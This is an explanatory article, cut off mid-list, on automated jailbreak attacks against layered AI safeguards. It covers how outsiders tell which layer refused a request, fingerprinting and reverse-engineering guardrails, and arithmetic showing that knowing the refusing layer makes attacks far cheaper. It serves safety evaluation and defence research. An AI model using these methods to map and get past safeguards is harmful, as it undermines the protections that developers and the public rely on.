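# Automated jailbreak attacks that adapt to identified defences, and the question of publishing them

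## What does it mean to adapt an automated jailbreak attack to a known defence?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Most jailbreaks work only for a narrow range of requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. Some people still look for jailbreaks by hand, trying one phrasing after another, but programs can now search for them automatically.

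Developers protect their systems mainly through safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and guardrails. A guardrail is a separate filter, often a smaller AI model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Large developers use both. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the protections around the company's Astra model as trained refusals, classifiers that monitor traffic, and later detection of misuse. The safeguard pipeline is the sequence of input filter, model and output filter that a request must get past.

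### One refusal, three possible causes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous toxin. The input filter reads the request first. If it classes the request as harmful, the system returns a stock refusal and the model never receives the question. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, gives "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" as a typical example. If the filter lets the request through, the model may decline in similar words because of its safety training. If the model complies, the output filter must still approve the answer. In the design tested in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the same model is instructed to review the finished answer for harm in a fresh context, and a refusal replaces the answer if the review finds any.

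The user sees a polite refusal in each case, but in the last one the model had already written the harmful answer, and only the output filter kept it from the user.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, put the arrangement into a formula. Write q for the request and m(q) for the model's answer. The input filter gives the request a score f_q(q) between 0 and 1, the output filter gives the answer a score f_r(m(q)), and each filter has a threshold, t_q and t_r. The user receives m(q) only if

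f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(m(q)) < t_r.

Otherwise the pipeline rejects the exchange. The formula needs no separate term for the model's own refusal, because a refusal is a possible value of m(q). Because the input filter runs first, a block there hides how the model and the output filter would have handled the request.

The refusal origin is the layer that produced a given refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted refusals by origin. They placed a text guardrail in front of an openly available model and sent 100 disguised harmful prompts. The guardrail blocked 28 of them, and the model refused 34 of those that got through. The guardrail therefore produced 45% of the refusals, although all 62 would normally be attributed to it in a results table. In another test, they sent 100 harmful requests as pictures of text to two guarded systems. The first refused all 100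 and the second refused 91, but the refusals came from different layers. The first system's guardrail could read images and produced 99 of the refusals. The second's could read only text, so the model produced all 91.

Zhang and colleagues could count easily because they ran the guardrails themselves and knew each one's exact stock sentence. Outsiders have to infer where a refusal came from by observing the system's behaviour. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) addresses this problem.

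Dividing defences into three layers is a simplification. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts them into six stages, which include rewriting the user's prompt and intervening inside the model while it generates. Some systems also cover more than one stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and checks the answer against it as the model writes. The final system adds small detectors that work on the model's internal activity, so a block there doesn't come from a pure input or output filter. Developers also don't always conceal what stopped a request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that users of the company's Claude Fable 5 model receive a notice when the safeguards block a request, and that the request then goes to another model, Opus 4.8.

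### Why an automated attack depends on feedback

An automated attack is a loop in which a program proposes an input, sends it, scores the response and uses the score to revise the next input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) finds this loop in otherwise dissimilar methods. Gradient methods use the model's internals to estimate which change of wording would help. Reinforcement learning rewards an attacking model for its successes, and evolutionary search mutates a pool of candidates and keeps the better ones. People who refine a prompt by trial and error follow the same loop less systematically.

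Wang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a maximisation. Among all possible prompts P, the attacker seeks the one with the highest value of

Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True],

where R is the model's response to P, G is the harmful goal, and JUDGE is a classifier that decides whether the response meets the goal. The expression contains a probability because the same prompt can draw different responses on different tries. A guardrail adds a second condition: it has to return "allow" on the same attempt. Early in a search the combined condition is usually false, and a long run of plain failures gives the program little to work with.

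How much the program learns from a failure depends on its access. Black-box access means being able to send inputs and see responses, with no view of the system's internals. Say an input filter blocks everything that scores 0.90 or more. A first prompt scores 0.98 and a revision scores 0.91. An attacker who could read the scores would keep the revision and carry on from there. With black-box access both attempts come back as refusals, and the progress is invisible. (Nasr and colleagues also apply the term to attackers who can see the main model's output probabilities, so two "black-box" results may rest on quite different amounts of information.)

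In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a target, which it used either for independent attempts or for a sequence of attempts in which it could see how each had gone. The sequential attacker succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased. The task was to make the target break a higher-priority instruction, which is related to jailbreaking but not the same, and the attacker's tool could return far more detail than a public service does.

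*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a finer comparison on one small open model, Qwen3-8B. The full method, with its specially designed reward, succeeded on 96% of requests. Success fell to 88% when the reward was a judge's harmfulness score from 0 to 10, and to 82% when it was only success or failure. When the program picked its moves at random, it succeeded on 64% of requests, and successful attacks took 4.53 turns on average instead of 1.71. These differences probably won't be the same size on a well-guarded commercial system. Still, the attack succeeded strikingly often with less informative rewards. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that got past strong deployed classifiers with one bit of information per query, though it set off many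 flags.

When a system has several defences in sequence, a refusal carries little information and is also ambiguous, because any of the defences could have caused it. Suppose an input filter blocks one draft of a request, while a second draft passes the filter but the model refuses it. A program that records only "refused" scores both drafts zero, so it may discard the second even though it got past the filter. Or it may spend its next fifty attempts making the first draft more persuasive to a model that never received it. Confusing the two defences matters because, as Hackett and Garraghan point out, the techniques that get past guardrails can differ substantially from those that get past safety training.

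### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a fixed set of prompts, typically ones that worked against an earlier model. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the term more strictly. Under its definition, the attacker builds the attack after the defence has been completely specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. If the defender then changes the defence, an adaptive attack has to take account of the new version.

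An automated attack isn't necessarily adaptive in this sense. Nasr and colleagues complain that many evaluations run a general-purpose attack program from earlier work, unchanged, against a new defence. Such a program may revise its prompt thousands of times and still target the wrong layer. Weak points vary from system to system. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports complete success against many models, but the attacks used different prompt templates for different models and, in some cases, relied on features that only one company's interface offered.

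Static tests make a defence look stronger than it is because they can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. An attacker searches for the failure instead of drawing inputs at random. This partly explains how Nasr and colleagues could break most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, when the original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

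### Kerckhoffs's principle

The justification for giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence in a test comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, so long as the key remains secret. By the same principle, any defence should be judged against an opponent who knows its design.

Machine-learning researchers adopted early the assumption that an attacker knows the defence. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) assumes an attacker who knows which learning algorithm is in use and how it operates. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues called this assumption the guiding principle for evaluations and saw no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. After language models arrived, much of the field went back to testing defences against fixed lists of prompts. Nasr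 and colleagues judge evaluation practice to be worse than it was in the study of image classifiers a decade earlier.

The principle does allow for secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace a secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. The layout of a safeguard pipeline seems much less likely to meet them. A developer cannot quickly replace its guarded categories, the kinds of content a guardrail looks for, without changing what the system protects. Reconnaissance, which means probing a system to identify its defences before trying to defeat them, is also designed to extract this kind of information. Hiding the layout may still slow an attacker down, but it is a poor basis for the system's safety.

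### The basic measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, because researchers commonly count an attack on a request as successful if any attempt works. McKenzie and colleagues allowed up to 40 attempts per request with one of their attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, one attempt per request would give a rate of 5%, and 40 would give 87%.

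How well a defence works also depends on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a guardrail on an older open model and found that it cut the success rate of an evolutionary search from 74% to 3%. A different attack, in which a second model rewrote its own prompts, got past the same guardrail 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Refusal rates measure something different from attack success. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse did not necessarily produce harmful answers.

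Over-refusal is the refusal of legitimate requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that their new system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a trial run. If all that traffic were legitimate, the number of wrongly stopped exchanges would fall from 38 to 5 in every 10,000. Research systems often have far higher rates. McKenzie and colleagues set their pipelines to refuse 15% of benign requests, which they call impractically high. Over-refusal also increases as safeguards are added. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack of seven safeguards wrongly refused 83% of benign test prompts, though they had tuned four of the seven to block only 1% of ordinary instructions.

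The two rates need to be read together, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Developers sometimes accept a bad result on one rate to improve the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched the model, because legitimate research and weapons work can look alike, and later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

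### Testers and attackers

Both authorised testers and malicious attackers run these loops. Authorised testers, or red-teamers, attack a system with the developer's permission so that the developer can repair it, while a malicious attacker wants to keep any attack that works for their own use. GPT-Red, the subject of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, is a model that OpenAI trained to attack OpenAI's own systems, mainly with instructions planted in material the target reads. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations test the safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on this testing.

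An employee with access to the logs can look up which layer refused a request, but an outside tester with black-box access needs reconnaissance as much as a malicious attacker does. Any method that helps one will help the other, at least in principle. How worrying this is depends first on how much knowing which layer refused improves an attack. If it improves attacks a lot, there is a harder question about whether researchers should publish methods for identifying that layer.

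## How can an outsider tell which layer refused and what it guards against?

Sometimes the response itself shows which layer refused and what it guards against. Large providers label many refusals and explain the labels in their public documentation. They do this because companies build products on their models through an API (a programming interface), and those companies' software must retry or give up depending on why a request failed.

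### What providers disclose

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three forms of refusal. If a safety classifier steps in, the response contains a field marked "refusal". If the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error code. If the model itself declines, the response is ordinary text. Anyone with an API account can tell a classifier block from a model refusal by reading one field. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models that work this way.

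The refusal usually names a policy area as well. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and a general category for other breaches of the usage policy. The policy field is empty when a refusal fits none of them. These labels don't fully reveal which layer refused, though. A classifier can stop a request before the model writes anything or partway through an answer. A stop partway through means the safeguards were still checking while the model wrote, but a stop before the first word doesn't show whether the classifier read only the request.

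Anthropic discloses this much because it wants developers to resend declined requests to another Claude model, and the recommended substitute depends on the category. Anthropic says it charges for some refusals that produce no output to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. The charge applies to the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, where the company measured few false positives as of September 2026. Cyber refusals that come before any output are free. Since the charge is only the normal price of a request, it makes a long automated search more expensive but doesn't stop it.

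Google's Gemini API also separates filter blocks from model refusals. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a filter block returns an error with a code. Three of the codes mean that a filter blocked the input, and their messages begin with "Input blocked:". A fourth, "safety", also means that a filter blocked the request, but it doesn't show whether the filter was checking the input or the response. In AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, a blocked request also shows the category of harm and its estimated probability, on a four-grade scale from negligible to high. A developer can learn more from even this coarse grade than from a plain refusal.

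The same page lists Gemini's adjustable filters: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. They are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google relies on the model's own safety for most uses. Other protections, such as those for child safety, are always on. For image generation, Google Cloud publishes a table that matches numeric codes to safety categories and shows whether the filter acted on the prompt or the finished image.

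Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, returns an error that names the filter category responsible for a refusal. Its documentation lists which filters check prompts, which check answers and how severe content must be to be blocked. The category sometimes identifies the layer, because the jailbreak filter checks only prompts and the filter for protected text checks only answers. The violence filter checks both, so its category alone doesn't show which layer refused.

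OpenAI's own API is less explicit. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, cyber_policy, whose meaning depends on the customer. For most organisations, it means they have temporarily lost access because suspicious activity crossed a threshold, so it doesn't identify the request responsible. For organisations with an agreement that OpenAI retains none of their data, the code can also apply to an individual request. OpenAI does name the domains it guards. Its API guidance singles out biology and chemistry as areas where it may restrict users, and *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that such requests may take longer while extra checks run.

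All these labels go to the API account holder. A member of the public who uses a shop's chatbot sees only what the shop displays, and Anthropic recommends that developers write their own refusal messages. The shop may also have put another company's guardrail in front of the model. Hackett and Garraghan point out that a block can then look like a successful response containing a generic apology, so an outsider must rely on the system's behaviour alone.

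### Comparing benign and malicious interactions

In July 2026, Hackett and Garraghan published a method for identifying which layer refused a request and what that layer guards against. The study is joint work by Lancaster University and Mindgard, an AI security testing company. The researchers assume black-box access and no prior knowledge of the system, and they call their method the first of its kind for detecting guardrails.

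An outsider can't tell from a single refusal which layer produced it, but a guardrail that blocks many requests tends to leave the same traces each time. The method looks for those traces by comparing how the system responds to benign prompts and then to malicious ones. The benign prompts cover varied subjects and should trigger neither a guardrail nor the model's safety training. The malicious prompts are of three kinds: prompt injection (text that tries to override the system's instructions), jailbreaks and toxic content. The researchers designed them to trigger a guardrail without giving the model much reason to refuse, because if the model would also refuse, either layer could have caused a change in behaviour.

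Hackett and Garraghan compare three classes of signal:

- HTTP signals come from the protocol that carries web traffic. Every response has a status code, with 200 meaning success, along with headers and a body that has a certain structure. A guardrail may change any of these.
- Lexical signals are matters of wording, such as an explicit statement that a filter blocked the request, or the same stock sentence in answer to quite different prompts.
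- Timing signals are the total response time and the estimated time per token, a token being the word or fragment of a word that a model generates at each step. An input filter can reply quickly because the model never starts writing.

Some of these features are numbers and others are categories, so the researchers use two statistical tests. For numerical features such as response time, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_b(x) be the share of benign interactions with a value of x or less, and F_m(x) the same share for malicious interactions. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

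D = max over x of |F_b(x) − F_m(x)|.

D is 0 when the two samples have the same distribution of values and 1 when they do not overlap. If ten benign requests each take more than two seconds and ten malicious ones each take less than one, D is 1. If the kind of request did not affect timing, complete separation in either direction would occur by chance about once in 92,000 trials.

For categorical features, such as whether the status code was unusual, they use Fisher's exact test. Suppose an unusual code appears in none of ten benign interactions and in eight of ten malicious ones. Given eight unusual codes among the twenty interactions, the test calculates the probability that all eight would fall in the malicious group if the kind of prompt had no effect. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight interactions from twenty, and all eight come from the malicious group in only 45 of them, so the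 probability is 45/125,970, or about 0.0004.

Ten prompts a side are enough to detect a guardrail that blocks most of the malicious ones, but they could miss a narrow or lenient guardrail. If the guardrail had reacted to four of the ten malicious prompts, the same calculation would give a probability of about 0.043, just under the customary 5% threshold. With three, the probability would be about 0.105, and the test would not count the guardrail as detected.

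Another problem is that when many features are tested, some will differ by chance. Hackett and Garraghan found differences with q-values below 0.001. A q-value is conventionally a probability corrected for the number of tests.

A significant difference doesn't prove that a guardrail exists, since an unprotected model also responds differently to hostile prompts. The method therefore considers the direction of each change, because more error codes or shorter response times fit a block better than the reverse. After detecting a guardrail, it records which signals accompanied the blocks and can compare this fingerprint with later refusals. It also compares the three sets of malicious prompts to see which kinds of content the guardrail detects.

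### What the experiment found

Hackett and Garraghan combined nine guardrails, six blocking patterns and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) into 162 guarded configurations. A blocking pattern is how the system reports a block, for example as an error code or as an ordinary-looking message. Each run used 40 prompts, ten benign and ten from each malicious set.

The method detected the guardrail in all 162 configurations and raised no false alarms on the unprotected controls. A simpler detector that used only HTTP signals found 67% of the guardrails, because some patterns left no trace in HTTP. We would expect that figure if two of the six patterns were invisible at that level. It therefore depends on which patterns the researchers chose and is weak evidence of how often HTTP signals would suffice on the public internet. A language model that judged the response texts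 detected 86% of the guardrails but also reported a guardrail in 33% of the unprotected controls.

Detection establishes only that a guardrail exists somewhere in the system. Attributing individual refusals is a separate task, and the researchers tested it on 100 prompts that they had not used to build the fingerprints. The average F1 score was 98%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of refusals labelled as guardrail blocks that really were guardrail blocks. Recall is the share of real guardrail blocks that received the label. F1 is their harmonic mean:

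F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a system produces 50 guardrail blocks and 50 model refusals. If a detector labels 50 of these 100 responses as guardrail blocks and is right about 49, its precision and recall are both 98%, and so is their harmonic mean, F1. F1 is low if either measure is low, so a detector can't score well by labelling only the most obvious block.

However, F1 does not directly count correct identifications of the model's own refusals. If 95 of 100 refusals came from the guardrail, a detector that labelled every one as a block would score about 97% without telling the two kinds apart. The 98% is therefore impressive only if the test prompts produced a reasonable number of both. It is also an average across nine guardrails. Five had perfect separation, so the other four averaged between 94% and 97% if each guardrail counts equally.

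The method recovered the six blocking patterns, and the categories it inferred broadly matched the vendors' claims about their products. The only mismatch was that a classifier its vendor describes as a prompt-injection detector also gave a weak signal for jailbreaks. This may not be an error, as the two kinds of prompt overlap.

### How far the results extend

The absence of false alarms is the least well-supported result, because it may come from only three controls. The judging model's 33% error rate would fit one mistake in three, and there would be three controls if the researchers ran each model once without a guardrail. With only three, a method that raised a false alarm half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising none. The true rate matters to attackers and testers because anyone who wrongly believes a guardrail is present will waste attempts trying to get past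 it.

The 162 successes also provide less evidence than 162 independent tests would, because they repeat the same nine guardrails behind different models and messages. A method that missed one guardrail product in five would still detect all nine in a sample about 13% of the time. The variety of blocking patterns does show that the method doesn't depend on one company's error format.

The researchers must have assembled the configurations for the study, because every guardrail appears with every pattern and every model. In a live product, several guardrails may act in sequence, server load may change from minute to minute, and the operator may alter the system between tests. Hackett and Garraghan advise security teams to repeat their tests whenever models, prompts or guardrails change, which implies that a fingerprint can go out of date. The experiment shows that the signals can separate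 the layers under controlled conditions, but not how often they would do so in a deployed product whose operator is trying to conceal them.

A commercial provider's model may have a guardrail even when the tester adds none, which makes it an unreliable unprotected control. When Zhang and colleagues sent one kind of encoded attack to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82–93% of the responses came back empty regardless of which defence they had added. They attributed the empty responses to a content filter in Anthropic's API. Hackett and Garraghan's experiment included the same model among its three. If a provider's filter was active there, a detector that correctly reported it would be marked wrong under the study's labels.

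Timing is the least reliable of the three signals. Hackett and Garraghan found that it could cause false positives, because malicious prompts sometimes lead an unguarded model to write shorter answers, which take less time. Safeguards can also slow a response, according to providers' documentation. OpenAI may hold back the answer to a suspicious request while it runs further checks. If a developer has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, a streamed answer from the substitute model begins only after the declined attempt. The user then waits longer and receives an answer where an outsider using this method would expect a refusal, although the API response names the model that replied.

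Comparing behaviour on benign and harmful inputs can also miss a guardrail that treats both alike. In an extreme case, two text-only guardrails that Zhang and colleagues tested on pictures of text blocked none of 100 harmful inputs and none of 200 benign ones. Someone who tested only with pictures might conclude that the system had no guardrail, even though the two guardrails blocked 100 and 81 of the 100 harmful requests, respectively, when these were sent as text.

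A guardrail that blocks too much creates the opposite problem. In the same study, some guardrails blocked roughly four-fifths of the harmless text prompts chosen for a benchmark because they looked suspicious. If a benign baseline contained prompts like those, a tester might see eight of ten benign interactions blocked and all ten malicious ones. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.24 for that result, which would not be evidence of a difference. The method works only with a baseline of plainly harmless requests, which Hackett and Garraghan used.

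The claim of "zero prior knowledge" also needs some qualification. The method requires no knowledge of the particular system, but the researchers chose in advance which three kinds of content to test, so it can't discover a category outside those three. The three did not include cyber harm or biological harm, two of the areas that Anthropic and OpenAI name publicly. For such areas, the providers' own documents are currently a better guide than the experiment.

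Zhang and colleagues find it odd that outsiders work to fingerprint each target, while evaluators who run their own guardrails generally publish only the total number of refusals, even though they could count each guardrail's blocks with little effort. Both approaches miss defences that rewrite a request instead of blocking it, because these produce no block to count.

Mindgard has a commercial interest in finding that testers need reconnaissance and that a method that needs few resources can provide it. The company sells a guardrail-testing service, which it advertises in *GuardBuster*, and its product documentation describes a feature that detects guardrails before deeper testing begins. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the company's experience attacking guardrails makes it well placed to study them. But it is a reason to want a replication by people who don't sell such services,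 on live systems whose owners can check the answers. Zhang and colleagues cite the 98% figure without having tested the method themselves.

### Identifying the guardrail product

Hackett and Garraghan's method can show that a guardrail exists and what it seems to detect. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to identify the specific product. Their method, AP-Test, starts with a list of candidate guardrails, all of which anyone can download. If one matches, an attacker can run a private copy and examine it without limits.

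AP-Test identifies a guardrail by its characteristic mistakes. For each candidate guardrail, a program searches for harmless text that the candidate wrongly flags as unsafe but that other guardrails and the main model should accept. If a system refuses this text, it probably uses that guardrail. AP-Test checks for input and output filters separately because an output filter reads only the model's answer, so the text has to appear there for the filter to flag it.

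A few refusals could have other causes, so AP-Test compares how often the system refuses the special texts with how often the candidate guardrail flags them when run alone. If, for example, the candidate flags 90% of them, a system that refuses 85% behaves much as it would if it contained that guardrail, while one that refuses 10% does not. The method converts the comparison into a match score between 0 and 1 and treats anything above 0.5 as a match. Yang and colleagues report that the exact cut-off made little difference.

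The researchers tested for four candidate guardrails in systems built around two models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. For each model they assembled eleven systems, one without a guardrail and ten with different guardrails. The input test classified every system correctly for every candidate. Accuracy is a generous measure here, because if only one of the eleven systems contains the candidate, a method that always answers "absent" is right 91% of the time. A more informative result came when the researchers removed the part of the search that keeps the text acceptable to other guardrails. AP-Test then tended to report Llama Guard 3 in a system that contained only WildGuard. The special text had become suspicious to guardrails in general, so a refusal no longer identified a particular product.

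AP-Test can only match a guardrail to the candidates on its list. Yang and colleagues defend their focus on open guardrails by noting that these are popular, with one downloaded more than a million times in March 2025. They count adaptations of an open guardrail as matches, and they argue that many companies will adapt one instead of creating their own. That expectation is plausible for small companies, but the large providers run their own classifiers, and AP-Test has no copy of a wholly proprietary classifier from which to learn its characteristic mistakes. A negative result would then show only that no candidate matched, and the system might still have a guardrail. Hackett and Garraghan's approach doesn't need a list, but it can't supply a copy of the guardrail to study.

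### Approximating a guardrail's decisions

An attacker who can't obtain the guardrail may try to imitate it. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes how to train a substitute model on a target system's responses until the substitute makes similar decisions. The attacker can then try out ideas on the substitute instead of on the live service. The substitute can work differently inside, as long as it predicts what the original would block.

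Unlike the two studies above, this one used the commercial services ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The researchers conclude that an attacker can closely approximate a guardrail's policy with modest resources. The modest resources are more troubling than the closeness, since small groups or individuals could then use the method. But close agreement is easier to reach than it sounds, because most requests are plainly harmless or plainly forbidden, and almost any filter will classify those the same way as the original. An attacker cares about the uncertain cases in between, and a substitute could be wrong about many of those while agreeing with the original overall.

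It can also be unclear what the substitute has copied, because outsiders can compare it only with the observable behaviour of a closed service. If they can't tell a guardrail block from a model refusal, the substitute may learn a mixture of the two. It would then predict refusals well but still mislead an attacker about which layer caused them. Reliable attribution of the sort that Hackett and Garraghan attempt would let the attacker train the substitute on guardrail blocks alone.

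Reverse-engineering also needs a long series of queries, informative responses and a target that stays the same. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* proposes a countermeasure for each: monitoring for sequences of requests that look like probing, withholding or obscuring responses to suspicious requests, and changing the guardrail's policy over time so that a copy becomes outdated. A reconnaissance run of 40 prompts gives a monitor much less to detect, and Hackett and Garraghan's method can succeed without finding the boundary between what the guardrail allows and what it blocks.

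## Why does knowing the refusing layer make an attack cheaper, and by how much?

Reconnaissance uses up attempts that an attacker could have made on the attack itself, so the 40 prompts that Hackett and Garraghan use are worthwhile only if they save more than 40 attempts later. Simple arithmetic shows that the saving can be very large in theory. The measurements are less clear. Several studies have found that attackers do better when they know more or get more feedback, but they either changed other conditions at the same time or tested a different kind of knowledge.

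### The credit-assignment problem

Working out which of several steps to credit or blame for a result is called the credit-assignment problem. An automated attack on a safeguard pipeline faces this problem when the attacker can see only whether a request got past all three layers.

Let a, b and c stand for the results at the three layers, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An attacker who sees only the final outcome observes the product

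a × b × c.

The product is 0 whether a draft would fail at one layer or all of them, so it gives the program no basis for keeping a change that solves only part of the problem.

An attacker who can see which layer refused can score each attempt by the number of layers it passed, from 0 to 3. Someone trying to get past the input filter can then count a refusal by the model as progress. Hackett and Garraghan argue that an attack aimed at the wrong layer wastes queries, but they report how accurately their method identifies the layer, not how many queries an attack saves by knowing it.

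How much there is to learn from the refusing layer depends on the system. In the test where Zhang and colleagues traced 45% of the refusals to the guardrail, an attacker who always blamed the guardrail would have been wrong 55% of the time, and one who always blamed the model 45% of the time. The uncertainty can be expressed in bits. If s is the guardrail's share of the refusals, learning the origin of one refusal provides on average

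H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits of information. For s = 0.45 this is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. In their test with pictures and a text-only guardrail, s was 0 and so was H(s). Anyone who knew that the guardrail couldn't read pictures would have gained nothing from a label on each refusal.

### The arithmetic of an ideal case

Suppose a pipeline has three layers, and a random change of wording gets past each layer 1 time in 100, independently of the others. A blind attacker has to get past all three on the same attempt. The chance of that is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, so the search takes a million attempts on average.

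An attacker who can see the refusing layer works on the input filter first and succeeds after 100 attempts on average. They keep the wording that worked, spend another 100 attempts on the model, and then 100 on the output filter. The total is about 300. For n layers that each let through a share p of attempts, the two averages are

blind search: 1/pⁿ
layer-by-layer search: n/p.

With one layer, knowing which layer refused doesn't reduce the number of attempts, because only that layer could have refused. With two layers, an attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average without that knowledge, and 200 when using it to search layer by layer. With three layers, the attacker needs about 3,300 times as many attempts without it.

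Knowing which layer refused a prompt helps an attacker most against systems with several strong layers, and helps little when one layer is strong and the other two are weak. If two layers each let through half of all attempts and the third lets through 1 in 100, a blind search takes 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 attempts, while a layer-by-layer search takes 2 + 2 + 100 = 104, about a quarter as many. If the attacker also needs 40 prompts for reconnaissance, the total rises to 144, which is more than a third of the blind search's 400.

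In the same example, an attacker starting a blind search learns only about 0.00002 bits from the average reply, because nearly every reply is the failure they expected. If the attacker can see which layer refused, the average reply provides about 0.08 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derived a general relation between information and the number of queries. Suppose an attacker wants to learn some unknown property of a system and will tolerate a probability ε of getting it wrong. Let I be the largest amount of information, in bits, that one reply can give about that property. The attacker then needs at least

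N = log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, however cleverly they choose them. With a tolerated error of 1%, a leak of 0.1 bits per reply means at least 67 queries, and a leak of 0.01 bits means at least 665.

They tested the relation on seven language models with three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, extraction of a system's hidden instructions, and recovery of information the researchers had made a model forget. Attackers who saw only the model's answer needed about a thousand queries. If they also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words, they needed about a hundred. Seeing the model's full written reasoning cut the number to a few dozen.

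For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the information roughly halved the number of queries. On a log-log plot of queries against information, the slopes for the seven models lay between −0.97 and −1.03, close to the theoretical prediction of −1. For attacks that didn't adapt, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so extra information saved few queries. Likewise, reconnaissance should help only if the attack then changes in response to the findings.

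Kaneko and Baldwin didn't test whether knowing which layer refused helps an attacker. They attacked models without adding a separate guardrail, so their attackers had no layers to tell apart. Their theorem is also about inferring a property, a somewhat different task from finding a prompt that works. They counted a jailbreak as successful if a moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful, even if the reply didn't usefully answer the request. Their experiments make it likely that labelling each refusal with the layer it came from would save queries, but the size of the saving they measured can't be assumed for such labels.

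### Where the ideal case breaks down

The figure of 300 holds only if a layer stays solved once the attacker has solved it. In practice, the same text has to get past every layer, and a change aimed at one can undo what worked on another. For instance, wording odd enough to get past a filter may also confuse the model into giving a useless answer.

To see how much this matters, let r be the chance that an already solved layer stays solved on any given attempt while the attacker works on the next one. The first layer still takes 1/p attempts. The second takes 1/(p × r), because attempts that fail at the first layer are wasted, and the third takes 1/(p × r²). With p at 1 in 100, the totals are:

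| Chance that a solved layer stays solved | Average attempts, layer by layer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 300 |
| 50% | 700 |
| 10% | 11,100 |
| 1% | 1,010,100 |

In the last row, the attacker does no better than with a blind search. Knowing which layer refused therefore helps an attacker only to the extent that it lets them find partial solutions and reuse them.

Layers can also share weaknesses, which helps the blind attacker. If every trick that fooled one layer also fooled the other two, the blind search would take 100 attempts, and knowing which layer refused would not reduce that number. McKenzie and colleagues accounted for this risk in their test pipelines by having the output filter read only the model's answer. A filter that also read the user's request might be fooled by whatever had fooled the input filter.

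Real attackers start with techniques that have worked on other systems, rather than choosing their wording at random. When there are only a few techniques to choose from, trying them all may take less effort than finding out which one suits the target. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on one open model, Pixtral 12B, harmful requests sent as pictures succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with a guardrail that could read images. Knowing which kind of guardrail was in place would help an attacker, but they could find out just as well by sending a handful of pictures.

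### STACK: attacking a pipeline one layer at a time

The best evidence on complete pipelines comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who describe an attacker's access with a grid. One side of the grid is about whether the attacker can tell the layers apart, and it has three levels:

- With separable access, the attacker can run each filter and the model on their own.
- With semi-separable access, every request has to go through the whole pipeline, but the attacker can tell which layer blocked it.
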